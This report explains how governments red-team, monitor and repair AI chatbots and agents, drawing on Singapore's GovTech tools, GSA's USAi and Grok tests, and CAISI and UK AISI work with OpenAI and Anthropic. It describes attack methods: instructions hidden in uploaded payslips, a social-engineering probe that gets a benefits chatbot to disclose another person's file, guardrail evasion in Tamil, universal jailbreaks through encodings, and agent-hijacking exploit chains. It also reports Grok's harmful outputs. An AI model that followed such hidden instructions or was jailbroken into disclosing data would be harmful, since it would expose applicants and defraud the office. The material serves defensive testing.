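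A release gate needs a rule about repeat runs because a chatbot's replies vary. Suppose the office blocks a release if any of 20 attempts redirects a payment. A chatbot that fails on 5% of attempts still has a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20). If developers can run the test up to three times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 74%. The office should therefore keep every run and count the results together.

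Litmus has only black-box access through an endpoint, so it can detect an insult or a leaked case file in a reply but presumably can't check whether an account was changed in the payment records.

Sentinel protects an application while people are using it. The application sends each message to Sentinel before the language model receives it, and each reply before the user sees it. GovTech lists separate guardrails for prompt injection, offensive language, personal information and off-topic questions, among other things. Sentinel returns scores from 0 to 1, and the application determines how to handle them. In a sample result from GovTech, one message scores 0.98 for jailbreaking and 0.29 for being off topic.

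GovTech's responsible AI playbook gives an example of how to use such scores. The last column shows how the benefits office might adapt that example.

| Score | GovTech's example | Possible response by the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | Log the content | Answer normally and keep a record |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | Warn the user | Redirect the applicant to the published rules, or escalate the conversation to a caseworker |
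| 0.67 to 1 | Block the content | Block the message and offer a telephone number |

The office's choice of thresholds affects honest applicants as well as attackers. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 daily messages are attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail might catch nine of them and flag 1% of the harmless messages, or about 100. More than nine in ten flagged messages would be harmless. At 0.8, it might catch only six attacks and flag ten harmless messages. The office could send messages with middling scores to a caseworker and block only those with the highest scores. GovTech warns that most machine-learning models need adjustment before their scores match real probabilities, so the office shouldn't read a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of an attack.

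A guardrail can only score the text it receives. If the office sends Sentinel the applicant's question but not the text of her payslip, an instruction hidden in the payslip reaches the model unchecked.

Neither tool appears to be compulsory across the Singaporean government. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) says agencies "can" test with Litmus and add Sentinel before launch. However, agencies that use the approved commercial models on PlatformAI, a government service for building AI applications, get Sentinel's guardrails automatically, according to Thian in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. Singapore's central technology policy, IM8, sets stricter controls for riskier systems, and these could include AI testing.

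CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports a written answer to parliament on 6 October 2026 from Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development. She said that before deploying an agent in the public service, the government considers what data and systems the agent can reach, what it is allowed to do and what would happen if it acted without authority. The government is still studying whether to add more rigorous testing and independently verifiable evidence of safety for high-risk uses.

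GovTech doesn't seem to have published how many applications Litmus has tested or how many attacks Sentinel has blocked. The government's bug bounty programme, which invites hackers to look for flaws, has found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities since 2018, but that figure covers government systems in general.

### What a model must pass to enter USAi

A model goes through three evaluations before GSA makes it available on USAi. According to FedScoop, the first tests safety, including whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red teaming. GSA doesn't appear to have published the attacks it uses or the scores a model needs to pass.

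GSA approves models by family, which saves work but relies on related models behaving alike. In GovTech's benchmark, a newer Qwen model refused fewer harmful prompts than its predecessor, so a family's approval may not be a reliable guide to how its next model will behave.

Agencies on USAi can see which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, described the arrangement in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). Each agency receives its own copy of USAi, with its own records of how people use the models and how the models behave. GSA can't see those records, and each agency decides which risks it will accept.

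GSA began charging for USAi in the autumn of 2026. Ryan Palmer, an official quoted by FedScoop, argued that the service was worth the price because GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing, so agencies can "just rapidly turn the key". This is a good reason for agencies not to each repeat the same basic tests. But GSA can't have tested a payment tool that an agency connects later, and a federal agency would still have a legal duty to test any high-impact system of its own.

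Published figures on USAi give the number of agencies using it, not the number of tests run. GSA's fiscal 2027 budget documents, quoted in GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, reported 15 pilot agencies and a substantial waiting list. According to a speech covered by MeriTalk, more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk for the same speech but puts the number of planned additions at 16, so the target is uncertain.

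### The tests of Grok

GSA's tests of Grok are its best documented, although it has released no scores. After Grok gave antisemitic replies in the summer of 2025, GSA's AI safety team and data scientists tested Grok 3 and Grok 4. An official told FedScoop that they tried to reproduce the replies and find the root cause, and also looked for systematic bias.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) may have used a tool called ViolentUTF. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok* describes a ViolentUTF-API project in GSA's public code repository and a related ViolentUTF project by the same GSA-affiliated user. The material includes a guide to testing language models for harms such as toxicity and misinformation. An associated paper mentions a trial with a large US government department. GSA didn't say whether it used other red-teaming platforms,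 and there seems to be no public confirmation that it ran ViolentUTF on Grok.

In September 2025, the official said GSA had determined that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, agencies could buy the model for 42 cents until March 2027. GSA said it was still "continuously monitoring and conducting safety benchmarks".

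A less favourable assessment came out early the next year. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes a GSA report's finding that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Grok was still missing from USAi, largely because of safety concerns. But the USAi website displayed xAI's logo. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that GSA evaluates models rigorously and had followed its established procedures.

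The two assessments don't necessarily conflict. The September guidelines may have required a system prompt and guardrails, while the later report described Grok without them. Outsiders can't know unless GSA publishes both documents.

A model must pass USAi's evaluations to be released on USAi, but not to be used elsewhere in the government. Agencies could buy Grok while it was off the platform, and a Pentagon spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the department looked forward to deploying it on GenAI.mil, its own AI service.

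### The partnership with CAISI

On 18 March 2026, GSA and CAISI announced an agreement to improve these evaluations. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), they would write guidelines for testing before deployment and create tools for agencies to measure a system's performance afterwards. GSA also promised checklists, help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and hands-on tests in real federal work.

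The partners don't appear to have published any of these guidelines, checklists or tools by the end of October 2026. CAISI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, came from an agreement with Scale AI that FedScoop dates to February 2025. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on NIST's public benchmarking programme in July, but that programme has no stated connection with USAi either.

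The agreement may have changed GSA's internal tests, but outsiders can't check. For its article *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, FedScoop asked GSA how it currently evaluated models, what its scoring criteria would be and whether it would publish the results. GSA's spokesman didn't respond.

### When a guardrail hides a weakness

GSA's phrase "unguarded configurations" points to a problem for any agency that uses a guardrail. Suppose a tester tries 100 hidden instructions on the benefits chatbot with the guardrail off, and the model follows 30 of them. Tested separately, the guardrail detects 90 of the same 100. If the guardrail's misses were unrelated to the model's failures, about three attacks would get past both.

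The model may follow none, some or all of the ten instructions that the guardrail misses. They may be so garbled that the model can't follow them, or they may be polite requests that it follows every time. The office has to attack the whole chatbot to find out how many it follows.

Testing only the whole chatbot, on the other hand, can hide the model's weaknesses. If only three attacks succeed, the office may conclude that its model is good at resisting hidden instructions, when the guardrail is blocking most of them. An attacker who discovers that the guardrail doesn't detect attacks written in Tamil can then get the model to follow three hidden instructions in ten.

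A guardrail can also hide the fact that a new model is worse. If the new model follows 60 of the 100 instructions where the old one followed 30, a test with the guardrail off makes the change obvious. With the guardrail on, successes might rise only from three to six, a difference that could easily be chance.

System prompts can hide weaknesses in the same way. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, an AI security company, found Grok 4 easy to jailbreak without a system prompt, and that it produced detailed harmful content. GPT-4o did better but scored only 33% for security. An agency that tested Grok 4 only with a carefully written system prompt could miss how much the model's security depended on that prompt, and staff might later shorten it to save money.

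In its playbook, GovTech recommends keeping guardrails separate from the model, so that teams can test and replace each independently. I think this is good advice, but GovTech goes too far in claiming that a guardrail with 95% accuracy in detecting offensive language makes the whole system at least 95% safe. Accuracy also counts the harmless messages that a guardrail correctly leaves unflagged, so if one message in 100 is offensive, a guardrail that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Even if the guardrail catches 95% of the offensive messages in a test, it may catch far fewer when an attacker is trying to get round it.

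GovTech also suggests combining several guardrails so that each catches attacks the others miss. Two guardrails that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but still 20% if both failed on the same Singlish phrases. GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* reports that the first version of LionGuard, Sentinel's filter for offensive language, had an F1 score of 58.4%. The second version did much better on this measure, which combines the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

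Sometimes a guardrail is the only practical remedy. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the British government's website, added one in 2024 after red teaming exposed problems that they didn't believe a better prompt could solve. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes the option of using a separate model call for each type of check. This would be more transparent and flexible, and would make it easier to find out which check had failed, but it would also be slower and more expensive. Developers who add a guardrail should keep the original attacks and rerun them with the guardrail off whenever the model changes.

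### Why a pass expires

The supplier can change the model or its built-in filters without changing the product name, so the benefits office's chatbot may pass every test in January and behave differently by March. The supplier's changes don't trigger the office's testing pipeline, which runs only when the office changes its code.

Staff can also introduce weaknesses when they change the system. A line added to the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier may also make it more likely to discuss another person's case. Grok's replies in 2025 followed an apparent change of this kind. A new document in the rule book can contradict an old one or contain a hidden instruction. If staff give the chatbot a tool that can move money, a weakness that used to produce a bad answer can cause an improper payment.

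The chatbot can also become less safe without changing, because attackers learn new methods. The January result is still a correct record of how the chatbot handled January's attacks.

Lawfare interprets federal policy as requiring agencies to reassess an AI system that presents a serious risk, rather than rely on an earlier approval. Its example is Grok, which had recently produced sexual images of people without their consent.

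An agency needs the supplier's cooperation to retest a commercial model. GSA's draft contract clause from early 2026 would have given the government a right to evaluate AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chose, which could include resistance to attack. On 1 October, GSA issued an AI purchasing policy for immediate use in new contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). An agency should check that its contract allows repeated attacks and requires notice before the supplier changes the model. Teo said that Singapore's government asks leading developers for access to their models where appropriate but doesn't require it, because a rigid rule could make companies share less.

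### What to retest

Running every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so the office needs to decide in advance which tests to run after each kind of change. This table is one reasonable starting point.

| What has changed | Repeat in full | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Every attack test, with the guardrail on and off, and new adaptive attacks | Tests of the guardrail alone |
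| The system prompt | Tests of refusals, disclosure and hidden instructions on the whole chatbot | Tests of the model alone |
| The rule book | Questions about the changed rules, and a search of new documents for hidden instructions | Other attacks |
| A tool or its permissions | Every attack that could misuse it, alone or with another tool, and new adaptive attacks | Tests of refusals and invented rules |
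| The guardrail or its thresholds | Tests of the guardrail alone, including harmless messages, and attacks on the whole chatbot | Tests of the model alone |
| Attackers' methods | The new attack and variations on it | The existing library |
| An attack succeeds, or nearly does, in live use | A reproduction of the attack, with variations | Related attacks |
| Nothing, as far as the office knows | Probes behind earlier critical findings, on a fixed schedule | Everything else |

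A sample is more likely to detect a new weakness that affects many probes. If a change makes 5% of the office's 2,400 probes succeed reliably, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the change affects only 1% of the probes, the chance is about 45%. The office should therefore run the probes for its most serious weaknesses every time and rotate its sample of the others so that it eventually covers them all.

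A small daily test can help detect an unannounced change of model. Probes that always fail are poor candidates, since the model could become considerably weaker before one worked. Probes that succeed about half the time are more sensitive. If a set of them normally produces around 50 successes in 100 independent attempts and one day produces 70, something has probably changed, and the office should run the full tests. The daily probes should use harmless instructions, such as asking the chatbot to include a code word in its reply.

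### What live monitoring adds

Live monitoring tracks what real people do, so it can catch problems that scheduled attacks miss. Those attacks run on a test copy with fictional records and cover only what testers have thought of. Monitoring can reveal that one account has uploaded 40 payslips in a day, that 12 applicants have suddenly asked for payments to the same bank account, or that honest applicants keep asking about a rule the chatbot gets wrong.

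Monitoring can't find a weakness that nobody has exploited yet, and it often detects an attack only after the damage has happened. It also can't measure an attack success rate, because the office doesn't know how many attacks it failed to recognise. If Sentinel blocks 40 injections in a month, the real number of attempts could be 41 or 400. In a scheduled test, the tester knows how many attacks there were and can repeat them on the next version.

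Reading random conversations is an inefficient way to find rare attacks. Suppose the office has 20,000 conversations a month, five of which contain successful attacks. Staff who read 200 at random have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the attacks. They would do better to review every conversation in which the chatbot changed a bank account, and use a smaller random sample to look for problems nobody expected.

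For agents, the records need to include actions as well as replies, because an agent can reach the right result through unauthorised actions that a check of the result alone would miss. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes a starter kit for testing agents that Singapore's IMDA launched in October 2026. The kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, whether it respected its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

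GovTech is also developing AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools for 150,000 public officers, with a register of who owns each agent and what it does. According to Berita Harian's *S'pura bakal bangun daftar ejen AI untuk kegunaan 150,000 pegawai awam*, the desk's controls can stop an agent from deleting files or emailing outsiders, and limit how many people it emails. These controls work even when monitoring fails to recognise an attack, because they apply to an action whatever the reason for it.

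Because agencies use separate copies of USAi, if someone tries the same hidden instruction on ten agencies, each may see only a single odd event. GSA can't see the pattern because it has no access to their records. The separation protects agencies' privacy, so it would be sensible to keep it and have agencies share only the attacks they detect, with personal details removed. A shared guardrail service such as Sentinel could compare attacks across agencies, but it isn't clear that GovTech does this.

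The office can also use its scheduled attacks to check the monitor. Under a fictional name, a tester uploads a payslip with a harmless hidden instruction to the live chatbot and records how long someone takes to respond to the alarm. If the alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, a fraudster who starts on Friday evening has more than two days before anyone sees it. The person on duty needs a way to switch off the payment tool immediately and keep the rest of the chatbot running, so that applicants can still ask about their rent.

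## From a finding to a repair

A finding is a record of a reproducible weakness, with evidence and a severity rating. After a platform produces a finding, someone has to repair the weakness or decide to operate the system with it. This step is harder to automate than the attack because it depends on who controls the faulty part and how the repair would affect honest users.

### One disclosure, from reproduction to closure

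Suppose an automated tester writes to the benefits chatbot as a fictional applicant called Ana. She says that her brother Ben is in hospital, gives his case number and asks whether his rent payment has gone through. The chatbot replies that the office has suspended the payment until the Quillmarsh Clinic sends a certificate. No such clinic exists. The testers planted the name in Ben's file, so the harness knows where the reply came from. (The office's figures in what follows are invented too.)

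The tester first repeats the conversation 50 times on fresh copies of the chatbot. The chatbot looks up Ben's file in 20 of these runs and discloses something from it in six. The tester then removes one detail at a time. Leaving out the hospital makes little difference, but the attack never works without the case number. The tester finds the reason in the tool log. The look-up tool returns any file whose number the chatbot supplies, regardless of who is logged in. The system therefore has two weaknesses: a stranger can persuade the model to request a file, and the tool doesn't check whether that person is allowed to see it.

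The test can't show whether anyone has already done this to a real applicant. To find out, the office searches its live logs for look-ups in which the case number didn't belong to the person who logged in. If it finds any, it also has a data breach to deal with and may have a legal duty to tell the people affected.

The office rates the finding critical because anyone with an account could use the attack, and a violent former partner could learn an applicant's new address. It switches off the look-up tool the same afternoon, which gives the engineers time to write a proper repair. Applicants can still ask the chatbot about the rules.

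Someone now has to take responsibility for the finding, because the chatbot team controls the system prompt, the database team controls the tool, and the supplier controls the model, so each can reasonably think the problem belongs to another. GovTech describes a similar difficulty with ordinary security findings in Singapore. Security staff can usually explain a weakness but can't change the code, and the engineers who can may not understand the weakness well enough to choose the right fix. Vendors and engineering teams do most of the repairs without direct access to the tools that produced the findings. The benefits office should therefore give the finding to someone who can get the database team to act, and attach the transcripts, the tool log and a script that reruns the attack.

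The database team rewrites the tool to refuse any case number that doesn't belong to the logged-in user. The tester then runs the attack 300 times with different wordings. The chatbot still asks for Ben's file in 118 conversations, and the tool refuses every time. The tester also looks for other routes to the same information, such as the document search or an error message that quotes the file. The office then keeps the attack as a regression test and repeats it after later changes to check that the weakness hasn't returned.

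The owner can close the finding once the attack fails and honest applicants can still use the chatbot for what they need. Someone else should confirm this, because the owner has an interest in closing the finding. One remaining risk is that Ana could pick up Ben's unlocked phone and ask about his case as Ben. The office can't prevent this at a reasonable cost, so a named official signs a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to operate a system with a known weakness. It should state its expiry date and the conditions it relies on, for example that the chatbot reveals payment dates but never addresses. Otherwise the acceptance may still be in force after the official has left and the chatbot has been given new tools.

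### Six possible repairs

The office had other options. The times in this table are rough estimates for an office that rents its model.

| Repair | Speed and cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours; cheap apart from the retest | Any wording that talks the model out of the new instruction |
| Add a guardrail | Days or weeks; a small cost and delay on every message | Disclosures the guardrail doesn't recognise, such as a paraphrase |
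| Narrow the data or tool permissions | Minutes to switch off a tool, weeks to rewrite one; the chatbot may do less | Harm through whatever access remains |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months; usually only the supplier can do it | The same failure at a lower rate, and perhaps new failures |
| Change to a different model | Days to connect it, weeks to retest everything | The new model's weaknesses, and the same unsafe tool |
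| Withdraw the chatbot | Minutes; applicants go back to the telephone queue | Harm from slower service, and anything already disclosed |

Quick repairs are useful as stopgaps. A new line in the system prompt can reduce disclosures the same day, while someone rewrites the tool. But the finding may then seem less urgent, and the rewrite may never happen. To prevent this, the office can record the new line as a temporary measure and leave the finding open.

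A guardrail can be much stronger than a line in a prompt, though a good one takes a lot of work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes classifiers that detect attempts to get dangerous information from a model. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system used 40 times less computing power than the researchers' baseline, so a strong guardrail need not be too expensive to run. But the result does not rule out attacks that work on some of the eight questions, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

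Changing models would have been a poor choice. A more resistant model might request Ben's file in only two of 50 conversations, but the tool would still return it.

The right repair depends on where the data came from. Suppose the office had trained its own copy of an open model on old decision letters, and the chatbot repeated a detail from one of them. The tool log would show no look-up, and a permission check on the tool would not prevent the leak. The office could filter replies for names and addresses as a temporary measure, but to remove the cause it would have to go back to a version of the model that had not been trained on the letters.

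### Removing a harm or making it rarer

Ben's details reach Ana only if the model requests his file and the software supplies it. Retraining makes that request less likely, and the permission check stops the software from supplying the file even if the model requests it.

The difference between retraining a model and adding a permission check matters most against an attacker who keeps trying. In the first test, 12% of attempts disclosed something. If the supplier retrains the model and the rate falls to 0.5%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts still has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A sound permission check would block all 500 because it applies the same rule each time.

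An engineer can also verify the permission check by reading its few lines of code and confirming that every request passes through them. To show that retraining had worked, the tester would need hundreds of attempts, repeated with every new version of the model. The tester's 300 attempts are still worthwhile, mainly because they might reveal a route around the check that the engineer has overlooked.

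All this works only if the check is in ordinary software that the model can't influence. If the tool relies on the chatbot to decide whether the user has a right to the file, Ana only has to persuade the chatbot, and the office still has the original vulnerability.

Developers don't expect training to eliminate attacks of this general kind. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports that OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and compares it to scams on the web. Newswav's *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers* reports that the fixed limits on agents in Singapore's AI Assistant Desk would stay in place even when officers connected outside AI tools. Such limits should survive a change of model, whereas the benefits of retraining are lost when the retrained model is replaced.

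Limiting an agent's permissions can't remove a harm that comes through access its job requires. A caseworker's agent may need the files of 80 families, and an instruction hidden in one family's letter could make it copy details from another's file. The office can reduce this risk by letting the agent open only one file at a time, clearing its memory between cases and leaving medical notes out of the copy it reads. But the agent must still read the file it is working on, so a hidden instruction could make it misreport that file. To guard against that, the office needs a model that better resists hidden instructions, a guardrail or a caseworker who checks the result.

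### How a repair can turn away honest people

Many people have good reasons to ask a benefits office about someone else. A daughter may be managing her father's claim, or a husband may want to know whether his wife's wages count. If the office adds "never discuss another person's case" to the system prompt, the chatbot may refuse to help either of them.

To measure this, the tester needs to run legitimate requests alongside the attacks. Here the office has 300 attempts to obtain someone else's data and 200 legitimate requests that mention another person.

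| Version of the chatbot | Attacks that disclosed data (of 300) | Honest requests it refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 36 | 4 |
| New line in the system prompt | 12 | 30 |
| Guardrail on replies | 9 | 16 |
| Tool limited to the user's own file | 0 | 22 |
| Tool limited to the user's own file and those of people who have authorised the user | 0 | 5 |

If the office receives 400 honest requests like these each day, the new line in the prompt raises daily refusals of them from about 8 to about 60. A tester who counted only attacks would see disclosures fall by two-thirds and might call the repair a success.

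The prompt performs badly because the model can judge only from the conversation, and a truthful daughter and a liar may type exactly the same words. The tool can check whether the father has named his daughter as his representative, which is why the last version stops every attack and refuses hardly anyone. However, staff have to keep the list of representatives accurate, because a mistake on it would let the wrong person in.

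Published figures for wrongful refusals are scarce. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports refusing 0.05% of messages in real traffic. That includes correct refusals, so the share of honest users turned away should be lower. The benefits office's rate will probably be higher. Anthropic built these safeguards mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which rarely come up in ordinary conversation. A guardrail that checks for personal details will find them in a large share of the office's legitimate messages.

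Most of these refusals would affect people who depend on a relative or a carer to deal with the office, and many of them may be unable to telephone instead. The office should therefore check both how many people were refused and who they were.

### What the contract has to settle

The office could repair the look-up tool without anyone's approval because it controls the chatbot's prompt, data and permissions. But the model generates requests for Ben's file in 40% of conversations, and only the supplier can change that. If the office rents the model through a cloud company, its request for a fix may have to go through that company first.

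Besides providing for repeated attacks and advance notice of model changes, the contract should require the supplier to tell the office when another customer reports a weakness that could also affect the office, because a fraudster who succeeds against one state's chatbot will probably try the same wording on a neighbouring state's.

The contract could also guarantee the tester access to the old version for, say, 90 days after a change. The tester could then run the same attack on both versions to see whether the repair made a difference.

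Deadlines are harder to write. If the contract says only "Repair critical findings within 30 days", the supplier could comply by teaching the model to refuse the exact message in the transcript. A better clause would define the repair by its result. For example, the office might require no more than three successes in 300 attempts with variations the supplier hasn't seen, and no more than ten refusals on the 200 honest requests. The supplier may fairly answer that nobody knows how to guarantee such a rate. In that case, the contract could let the office leave without a penalty if the supplier misses the target, so that the office can change models or cut the chatbot's permissions and pay less.

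A single state office has little power to get these terms from a large AI company. A central buyer such as GSA has more, and could negotiate them once for every agency. The contractor security framework that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act could impose some of these terms on defence suppliers.

### What CAISI's findings led to

The best-documented repairs after government tests were to company products, not to systems an agency had deployed. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Both accounts describe voluntary arrangements, and the companies had a reason to present the results favorably. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute referred readers to the two accounts.

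According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand the product, and then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two new software vulnerabilities of the traditional kind. The testers first thought that other security measures made both useless to an attacker. They then combined the two vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, and the full chain worked about half the time.

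A triage system that rated each vulnerability separately could have marked both as low and left them unfixed for months. An office should therefore check new findings against its old low-rated ones, especially for agents, because an attacker who can redirect an agent may be able to exploit flaws that were previously out of reach.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. OpenAI doesn't describe the repair or mention a retest by CAISI. The speed is plausible if engineers changed ordinary code, since blocking any one step would stop the attack. Making the model resistant to hijacking in a day would be much more surprising. A basic retest would have needed only a few attempts. If the attack still worked half the time, the chance of it failing ten times in a row would have been only about one in 1,000. Ten failures wouldn't have shown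 whether a modified version of the attack would fail too.

The British institute's work with OpenAI was slower and included more retesting. From May to August 2025, its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they probed it again. The two organisations met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. Testing the complete product also exposed settings that let harmful material in or out without a check by the moderation system.

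By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags, so monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and led to a ban. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers and shown them its monitoring models' written reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Making attacks slower, more difficult and easier to notice seems a realistic standard for this kind of repair. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after, so readers can't tell how much harder the attacks became.

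Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how the choice of repair can depend on the finding. The testers attacked several versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, before and after release. Anthropic patched a weakness to false claims of human review and improved its detection of ciphers. But when the testers built a universal jailbreak that hid an entire harmful exchange in an encoding, Anthropic restructured its safeguards against that whole class of attack, because a patch would have stopped only that one example.

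The benefits office faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If it blocks one wording and the next five variations still work, blocking more wordings is probably a waste of time.

Anthropic gave the testers unprotected and fully protected versions of its models, along with the classifiers' scores, so that they could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding. The two sides spoke daily at critical times. The government teams also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account. Testers received successive versions, but Anthropic doesn't say how long repairs took, which ones the testers retested, or how often the old attacks still worked.

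Both companies could change the model, the classifiers and the surrounding software themselves. An agency that rents its model can change only part of the system, so one business day is a poor guide to how quickly it could fix the same problem.

### How long repairs take

OpenAI's one business day is the only repair time in either company's account. GovTech Singapore doesn't appear to have published how long it takes to repair a problem after Litmus finds it. GovTech says that systems typically carry tens to hundreds of open findings from ordinary security work, which is some evidence of a backlog there.

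If governments start to publish repair times, readers will need to know when the measurement starts and stops. In the disclosure case, the office contained the harm in an afternoon by switching off the tool, but the rewrite might take three weeks and the retest another two days. An office could truthfully report any of these as its repair time.

Averages can mislead too. Suppose an office has ten findings. It closed six of them in 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 14 days, and the other four are still open after 90. The average for the closed findings is an excellent-looking six days. The median for all ten is 11 days, but even that doesn't show that four are still open. A report should therefore give the number and age of open findings at each level of severity, and count risk acceptances separately, because signing one is much quicker than repairing a flaw.

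### Findings in the federal security system

A federal agency running the benefits chatbot would already have procedures for security weaknesses. A federal system normally needs an authorisation to operate, a senior official's signed decision that its security risks are acceptable. The agency records known weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones, which lists an owner, the resources required and a due date for each. Public catalogues such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assign numbers to flaws in widely used products so that organisations can check whether they have an affected version.

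For the faulty look-up tool, the plan would name the database team, set a date and list the new permission check as the milestone. After the retest, the agency could close the entry and put the evidence in its authorisation file. The tool wouldn't need a CVE number unless other organisations also used it.

The model's tendency to ask for strangers' files doesn't fit the plan well, because an entry is supposed to end and this weakness may only become rarer. The agency could set a milestone such as "no more than three successes in 300 attempts by 1 March" and have the authorising official accept the remaining risk. That is better than closing the entry after one clean run or extending its due date every quarter for years.

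Catalogues list flaws by software version, so an engineer can see that version 4.2 has a flaw and install version 4.3. A prompt injection may work on every current model, though at different rates, with no repaired version to install. Ordinary scanning software compares installed versions with the catalogue, so it can't detect whether an agency is exposed to such an attack. The agency has to run the attack on its own application. Publishing the exact wording of an attack is also riskier when no complete repair exists.

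A system's authorisation may be out of date, because agencies have traditionally renewed authorisations every few years, while a supplier may replace a model several times a year. An agency could make its authorisation conditional on the regression tests, so that a critical failure sends the system back to the authorising official. Some findings, such as biased advice, may need a separate process, because the security staff who manage these records may not consider them a security matter.

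The Pentagon makes these decisions under the Risk Management Framework, which the military services don't all apply in the same way. MeriTalk reports that the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill would standardise the framework across the services. That would be a good opportunity to agree on one way to record a weakness measured by how often an attack succeeds.

### Sharing findings between agencies

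Another agency can't do much with a report that "the chatbot disclosed personal data", because it also needs the probe, the model's version, the chatbot's permissions, the success rate and the effect of the repair on legitimate requests. In the disclosure case, the most useful advice to share is to check whether the look-up tool accepts a case number from the model without verifying it. An agency with a different model and a different kind of record could act on that advice, whereas the story about Ben in hospital might not work on its chatbot.

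The House's fiscal 2027 defence bill would create a system inside the Pentagon for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Under section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text, the defence secretary would choose an official to receive the reports, look for patterns and issue alerts. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith without retaliation. The programme would also need a way to obtain the relevant logs and model information in time to be useful. Many outside testers lack that access.

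The official would decide whether each report needs a response locally, by the programme that runs the system, or across the whole department. For the two higher levels, the official would coordinate measures such as repairs, retests or limits on deployment. A department-wide case would also require a written plan for correcting the problem and validation that the plan's measures "have been implemented before continued operational use".

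This last requirement can be met by showing that a team has installed a guardrail, without showing that the guardrail stops the attack. The official may order a retest, but the text doesn't require one. It also sets no deadline for repairs and calls only for "prompt" reporting.

But the definitions are broad. Incidents include near misses that could have caused significant harm, and vulnerabilities include weaknesses that could lead to "unintended behavior". Almost any language model has such weaknesses, so the official would need a threshold to avoid thousands of trivial reports. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that many details remain vague.

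From 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send Congress an unclassified annual report, with a classified annex if necessary. It would give the number of reports submitted in each category, the main trends and the corrective actions taken. This could become the first regular account of how the Pentagon repairs its AI, though the text doesn't require it to include repair times. The programme wouldn't cover civilian agencies' systems, such as a benefits chatbot.

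The programme was in the bill that the House passed in July, according to MeriTalk. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House also attached a disputed voter identification measure, which Senate Republican leaders have said they don't have the votes to pass. By early December, leaders of both chambers were settling a final defence package, and *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that people familiar with the talks expected its release within days. It isn't clear whether the negotiators kept the reporting programme. If they didn't, the secretary could still set up much of it by order, but a later secretary could cancel it just as easily.
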